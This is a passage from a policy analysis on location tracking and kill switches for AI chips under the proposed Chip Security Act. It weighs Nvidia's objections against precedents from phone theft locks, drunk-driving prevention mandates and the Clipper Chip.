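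Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

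This is Congressman Foster's memory of private conversations, and he is a sponsor of the act. But his account is plausible. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia itself as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Google was reportedly tracking its own chips by 2025.

The industry and its critics are partly talking about different things. Engineers can clearly build a location check that works on a cooperative customer's chips, but nobody has shown that one would work on hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries when some owners are trying to defeat it. This is a good reason to test the system before relying on it, though it is a weak objection to the 2026 text, which would let a company use audits if pings proved unreliable. As the Action Fund complains, the trade groups' demand for validation at a global scale is also hard to meet if nobody may deploy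 the technology until it has passed.

Supporters suspect a financial motive, as Gascón did with the carriers. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, as saying companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable." Chipmakers earn money from the first sale of a chip that is later smuggled, so they have a reason to resist tracking, but their technical objections could still be right.

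### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own products have weakened the claim that tracking is impractical. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling.

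On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a wider program to oversee how customers buy, install and use its technology. The program will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. This software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia, ulusal güvenlik ve ihracat kontrollerine uyum programlarını genişletiyor*. Nvidia also promised on-site checks after shipment and created the post of chief compliance officer, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026).

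The timing suggests that political pressure was a major reason for Nvidia's announcement. Huang was due to appear before Congress the next day, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026). House members then questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

Nvidia's requirement is narrower than the act because it covers only one type of customer, and Nvidia can change it at any time. AiSeek says it applies only to new cloud providers outside the United States, while Faisal and Anadolu Ajansı mention no such limit. If AiSeek is right, companies that already have large numbers of Nvidia chips could be unaffected. Nvidia said the software was already running on more than 100,000 data center chips. Unless the true count is well above 100,000, that is fewer than the Action Fund's estimate of the number smuggled to China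 in 2024.

The software also works only if customers are willing to run it. An intermediary who plans to send chips to China might never install it, or might buy as an ordinary company instead of a neocloud. Fleet Intelligence should be most useful for confirming that honest customers still have their chips, which would leave BIS with fewer places to search for missing ones.

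## Do the reasons phone kill switches were accepted apply to AI chips?

A phone's theft lock protects the owner against a thief, whereas an export control on an AI chip serves the US government and may work against the chip's own buyer. The phone laws are therefore a good precedent for requiring manufacturers to build in a security feature, but a poor one for disabling chips against their owners' wishes.

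### Why people accepted the phone lock

Three groups had to accept the lock. Legislators passed the laws, phone makers stopped fighting California's, and owners left the lock on. A reason that persuaded one group may have meant little to another. The major phone makers adopted similar locks within about two years, so nobody can compare owners who had a free, reversible lock with similar owners who had a permanent one.

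The best-supported reason phone kill switches were accepted is that they were already on sale. Apple released Activation Lock eleven months before Governor Brown signed California's law, and made it the default well before the law applied to any phone, so most iPhone owners had nothing new to get used to. Legislators could examine a working lock, and phone makers dropped their opposition as the bill moved closer to what they were selling or had announced.

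There is also good evidence that the opt-out helped the bill pass. The bill failed in the Senate when it required shops to sell phones with the lock on, and passed two weeks later when it required only a prompt, though other amendments may have helped. The California Legislature still wanted owners who declined the lock to understand that it was meant to prevent unauthorized use. Few owners seem to refuse it, since about nine in ten British iPhone users keep it on. People may tolerate a default more easily when they know they can change it, but that is a guess.

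Owner control probably mattered too, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the other reasons. Critics worried about police, hackers and companies, and hardly anyone objected to owners disabling their own phones. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed California's bill even though the bill let owners decline or reverse the lock, so owner control did not satisfy every critic.

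Being able to reverse a lock may have kept mistakes from becoming scandals. When someone locked Australian iPhones for ransom in 2014, owners who had set a passcode could unlock them. But reversibility wasn't enough to get Minnesota's first House bill passed. The bill required a reversible switch, and legislators abandoned it for a much weaker requirement.

Legislators took up the subject because phone theft was a visible crime. But phone theft was also a familiar problem in New York City and Chicago, so its visibility doesn't explain why Minnesota and California passed laws when similar bills failed in New York and Illinois.

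There is less evidence for the last two reasons. California's law has the narrow purpose of deterring theft and protecting the privacy of people whose phones are in someone else's hands. That narrowness mattered to civil liberties groups, but most buyers probably never read the law. The idea that the lack of an extra charge helped people accept the locks is mostly conjecture. California's law doesn't mention price. Nearly everyone in Duckworth's survey objected to paying more, but Apple's and Google's locks were free from the start, so nobody learned how many owners would have refused a fee.

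### The dispute over drunk-driving technology in cars

A federal requirement for cars has met far more public resistance. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers. The technology could measure a driver's blood alcohol, monitor their driving, or both. If it detected impairment, it would have to "prevent or limit" the car's operation. Opponents call this a kill switch, although the act does not require anyone to be able to stop a car remotely.

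The requirement is not yet in force. NHTSA's original deadline for a rule was November 2024, and the act allows an extension to November 15, 2027, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. Fix (2026) wrote in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the mandate, that the agency had not formally proposed a rule as of October 24, 2026.

The main obstacle is that no system on the market works well enough. NHTSA told Congress in its February report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), that no available product could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and without any action by the driver. It warned that even 99.9 percent accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors a year.

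A rough calculation suggests that the number could be higher still. The report cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of drunk driving. Suppose that each episode is one trip and that the system is right 99.9 percent of the time for drunk and sober drivers alike:

drunk trips correctly stopped: 127 million × 0.999 ≈ 127 million

sober trips wrongly stopped: 226.9 billion × 0.001 ≈ 227 million

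Almost two-thirds of the drivers the drunk-driving detector stopped would be sober, because sober trips are so much more common than drunk ones that even a tiny error rate affects many people. A phone's theft lock avoids this problem because it checks a password rather than estimating anyone's condition.

The harm from wrongly disabling a car also depends on whether it is moving. A car that won't start leaves its driver stranded, but NHTSA warned that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. The agency was still studying what a car should do in that situation.

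Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, told the House in January 2026 that the dashboard would become "your judge, your jury and your executioner." *GOP Lawmakers Want FISA Amendment Amid 'Kill Switch' Car Surveillance Fears* (2026) also covers viral videos claiming that the government would soon be able to shut off cars.

 Massie conceded that the technology did not exist yet.

Other opponents object that drivers would have no choice. Representative John James of Michigan said in a press release that Americans should be free to decide whether to use an advanced safety feature. Activists who wrote to Senator Ted Cruz feared that a car could in effect convict its driver of a crime without a trial, according to *‘Kill Switch’ Drunk Driving Prevention Technology Raises Concerns for Grassroots Activists*, from Representative Cloud's office.

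Supporters have sometimes overstated their reply. In a statement published by MADD (Mothers Against Drunk Driving), Representative Debbie Dingell called it "blatantly false" that the technology would track drivers' location, monitor their performance or shut cars down in the middle of the road. The act doesn't require location tracking, but it lists monitoring a driver's performance as one of the possible methods. It also leaves NHTSA to decide what happens to a car that is already moving.

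The mandate has survived so far. On January 22, 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to cut off its funding, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In April, Roy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) proposed repealing the mandate. A separate repeal bill was still in committee when CBT News published *Controversial Kill Switch Mandate Lives On*.

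The mandate's problem was not a lack of public support. *Public Support for Vehicle Technology to Prevent Operation by Impaired Drivers* (Ehsani, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 2,274 American adults, in which 63.4 percent supported the mandate, though they were judging a system that was not yet on sale. Only 37.4 percent wanted cell phone blockers in all new cars, and 30.7 percent wanted speed limiters, so people were not simply approving every safety device.

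The car mandate also has a narrow purpose and addresses a very visible harm. Crashes involving a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in 2023. The mandate still provoked a bitter dispute, despite majority support. It lacks a working product, a right to opt out and control by the person using the device, so the comparison can't show which of the three matters most. Politics may also explain part of the difference, because James connected the issue to his opposition to electric vehicle mandates.

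### Nvidia's objection to the phone comparison

Nvidia rejected the comparison between phones and chips in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that finding or wiping a phone remotely is an optional software feature that the user controls, while a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control. It compared a chip kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

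California's law undercuts part of this argument. The phone's maker or operating system provider has to supply the theft lock, even though the owner can choose not to use it. Nvidia's position is closer to the phone maker's, so the phone laws support requiring it to build in a security feature, but not requiring its customers to keep that feature on.

The distinction between hardware and software is also weaker than Nvidia suggested. California's law allows either kind of kill switch, and Android's lock relies on a protected part of the phone's memory. A software control can be as hard for an owner to bypass as a hardware one, particularly if the device won't work without permission from the maker's server.

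The sound part of Nvidia's argument is its point about user control. Apple runs the activation servers but follows the phone owner's instructions, whereas a control meant to stop chip smuggling has to work even when the chip's owner objects.

Nvidia also pointed out that hospitals, air traffic systems and self-driving cars use its processors. This is a good reason to fear a remote shutdown of every Nvidia product, but a weaker objection to the 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which covers data center chips and accepts checks that leave them running.

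### The Clipper Chip

Nvidia compares kill switches in AI chips to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them through "key escrow", in which a third party stores copies of the decryption keys. Security researchers found serious flaws in the system. Nvidia argues that key escrow created central targets for attackers and that government access undermined users' confidence just by existing.

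The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, answers that a location check would be very different from the Clipper Chip. Companies could add the check with a software update, whereas the Clipper Chip required new hardware. The check would not reveal what a chip was computing, and companies would run it openly, without secret algorithms like Clipper's.

The second difference matters most, and the Action Fund has the better argument on it. Someone who broke into a location-checking system might learn where chips were, or make a smuggled chip appear to be in the right place, but could not read a customer's data or turn off the chip.

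Nvidia's comparison is more convincing for remote shutdown. Someone would have to hold the secret keys that authorize shutdown commands, and a thief who stole them might be able to stop many chips at once. With a boot lock, stolen keys would instead let smugglers issue their own licenses, and an attack that prevented renewals could disable honest customers' chips.

### The case for the comparison

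Nvidia's post attributed the phone comparison to "some" people without naming them. Dorsey (2026), a former Heritage Foundation analyst, made a similar argument in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writing that if people can follow a pizza or an Uber, the United States should be able to follow its most important technology. These examples show that tracking is cheap and familiar. But Uber drivers agree to share their location to get work, while chip smugglers have a strong incentive to hide theirs.

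Dorsey's more useful point is that Nvidia already offers location monitoring but makes it optional for customers. Prosecutors complained that Samsung's first theft lock was optional too. In both cases, much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, so too few buyers may turn the feature on unless a law or a default encourages it.

The phone laws also strengthen this case by showing that legislators can require a result without choosing a particular technology, and that an industry may adopt a feature it once resisted. And if an unlicensed chip were useless in every country, as a locked iPhone is meant to be, smugglers would have far fewer working chips to sell.

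The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location software would meet Nvidia's own test because it would be transparent and under the control of the chip's owner. The software would use remote attestation, an existing feature through which a chip proves its identity and configuration to another computer. Data center operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, so a rough location would add little to what companies collect.

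This is a good answer to the claim that a location check must be a backdoor. However, the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as approving of "software features, controlled by the user" and leaves out the preceding word, "optional". The omission matters because a required check is not optional, and an owner who could turn the check off without consequences could also smuggle the chip.

### Four ways to disable a chip

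The phone comparison weakens as control moves away from the chip's owner. These four cases all involve disabling chips, and the Chip Security Act does not direct the government to require that.

| Case | Who consents? | Who is the adversary? | Who can reverse it? | What could an error cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner disables stolen chips | The owner | The thief | The owner | The owner's computing time |
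| A buyer accepts a license condition | The buyer, at purchase | A buyer who breaks the terms | The license issuer | An honest customer's data center stops |
| A maker disables resold chips | The first buyer, at most | Whoever now has the chips | The maker | An innocent buyer loses the use of the chips |
| A government orders a shutdown | Possibly nobody who uses them | The owner or the owner's country | The government | Many services fail at once |

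**An owner disabling stolen chips** is very similar to an owner disabling a stolen phone. Google tracks its own chips partly to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Unlike a phone's owner, a data center's owner may rent chips to hundreds of customers, who would also suffer from a mistaken shutdown, but the owner would have a strong incentive to correct the mistake. Letting owners disable stolen chips would do little to stop smugglers who buy their chips.

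A license condition is more like an employer's control over a work phone. The employee can use the phone but cannot remove the employer's lock, and has agreed to this as part of the job. A chip buyer might similarly accept a license that expires unless the chips stay in an approved place. That consent means less if the buyer could not get comparable chips without the condition.

Errors could be expensive even if they were brief. Suppose a data center rents out 10,000 chips for $2 an hour each and a faulty renewal stops them all for a day:

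10,000 × $2 × 24 = $480,000 in lost rent

A grace period would reduce this risk, because the issuer could fix a mistake before the chips stopped, but it would also give a smuggler more time to use them. Nvidia's new requirement that some foreign cloud companies run its location software is much milder, since the software reports on the chips without disabling them.

If a maker disables resold chips, their new owner may never have agreed to the lock. A company could buy used chips in good faith from a seller who had broken an export rule. Someone buying a used iPhone can refuse it if it shows the Activation Lock screen, or ask the previous owner to remove the lock. If the chip maker controls the lock, the previous owner might be unable to remove it, and the chips might stop working months after the sale. This case best fits Nvidia's analogy of the dealer and the parking brake.

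The maker would also have a conflict of interest, because used chips compete with new ones. Bruce Schneier had a similar worry about phone companies. An independent appeal would help, but the buyer could lose a lot of money while waiting for a decision.

A government-ordered chip shutdown has even less in common with the phone laws. California's court-order rule limits government use of the theft lock, and the closest phone precedent is the federal proposal to disable contraband phones in prisons. With chips, the target might be a foreign company with little chance of challenging the order. If the chips ran a hospital's or a bank's systems, the damage would extend well beyond that company, and restoring the chips would not undo it.

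Automatically shutting down chips that fail a location check would be risky even if the check were very accurate. Suppose smugglers divert 10,000 of a million exported chips, and the check classifies 99 percent of both smuggled and legitimate chips correctly. It would flag 9,900 smuggled chips, but also 1 percent of the 990,000 legitimate ones, which is another 9,900. Investigators would find it useful that half the flagged chips were smuggled, but automatic shutdown would disable 9,900 legitimate chips. This is a good reason to use location checks to decide where to investigate, and to leave the flagged chips running while investigators look into them.

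### Why an opt-out would defeat export enforcement

A phone owner who opts out of the theft lock mainly gives up their own protection, and a thief cannot opt out for them. If chip buyers could opt out, the buyer doing so might be the smuggler the lock is meant to stop.

Smugglers often work through shell companies in countries that face no export limits, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. It cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Nobody had to steal those chips, so a lock that the registered buyer could turn off would not have stopped the trade.

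High coverage is therefore much less useful for chips than for phones. If five of 100 chip buyers opt out of the location check, 95 percent still use it. But if two of the 100 plan to smuggle, they will almost certainly be among the five, so the check may catch nobody. By contrast, if 95 percent of phones have a theft lock, a thief choosing phones at random will usually get a locked one.

An opt-out could still be useful if buyers who chose it were inspected in another way. The government would then have to visit five buyers instead of 100. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 works somewhat like this. Rehman noted that it accepts about four methods, including on-site audits. A company could therefore avoid pings but would still face some oversight.

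Mandatory location checks could help catch chip smugglers, though critics doubt it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that responsible companies would bear most of the cost, while smugglers would continue to hide behind middlemen and complicated financing. The cost to honest companies is real, but a hidden buyer still has to keep the chips somewhere. If the check is hard to fake, a false name on the invoice won't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing response would give investigators a lead.

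### Why foreign buyers may distrust even a narrow control

Foreign buyers might reasonably worry that a location check could lead to stronger controls. The original bill directed officials to assess such controls, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The 2026 version still leaves room for them. A buyer who plans to use a data center for years has to consider future rules as well as current ones.

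Buyers may also find it hard to confirm what the software does. They can test whether a location check leaves a chip running today, but the maker could add other functions in an update. Even if Nvidia promised not to, and the US government had no plan to ask, a foreign government might still not want an important data center to depend on that promise. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology.

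China has encouraged this distrust. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in July 2025, and *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, said location trackers had reportedly already been found in some US exports. These warnings are weak evidence of a hidden control, but they show that a competitor can use even a limited American proposal to frighten buyers.

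Still, people abroad accept some devices that an American company could disable. British iPhone owners overwhelmingly leave Activation Lock on, even though it depends on Apple's servers, and in return they get protection from theft. Chip buyers might similarly accept a location check if it got them better chips or faster approval.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that this is a realistic bargain, because broad export limits make the United States look like an unreliable supplier. But the 2026 bill doesn't commit the United States to relaxing those limits, so buyers could accept the checks, and the new risk that comes with them, and still face the same limits.

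Independent experts could inspect the software, and customers could refuse any update that added a shutdown feature. That would give honest buyers a better reason to trust the system than a promise from Nvidia or the US government. But smugglers could refuse updates too, including those that fixed flaws in the location check.
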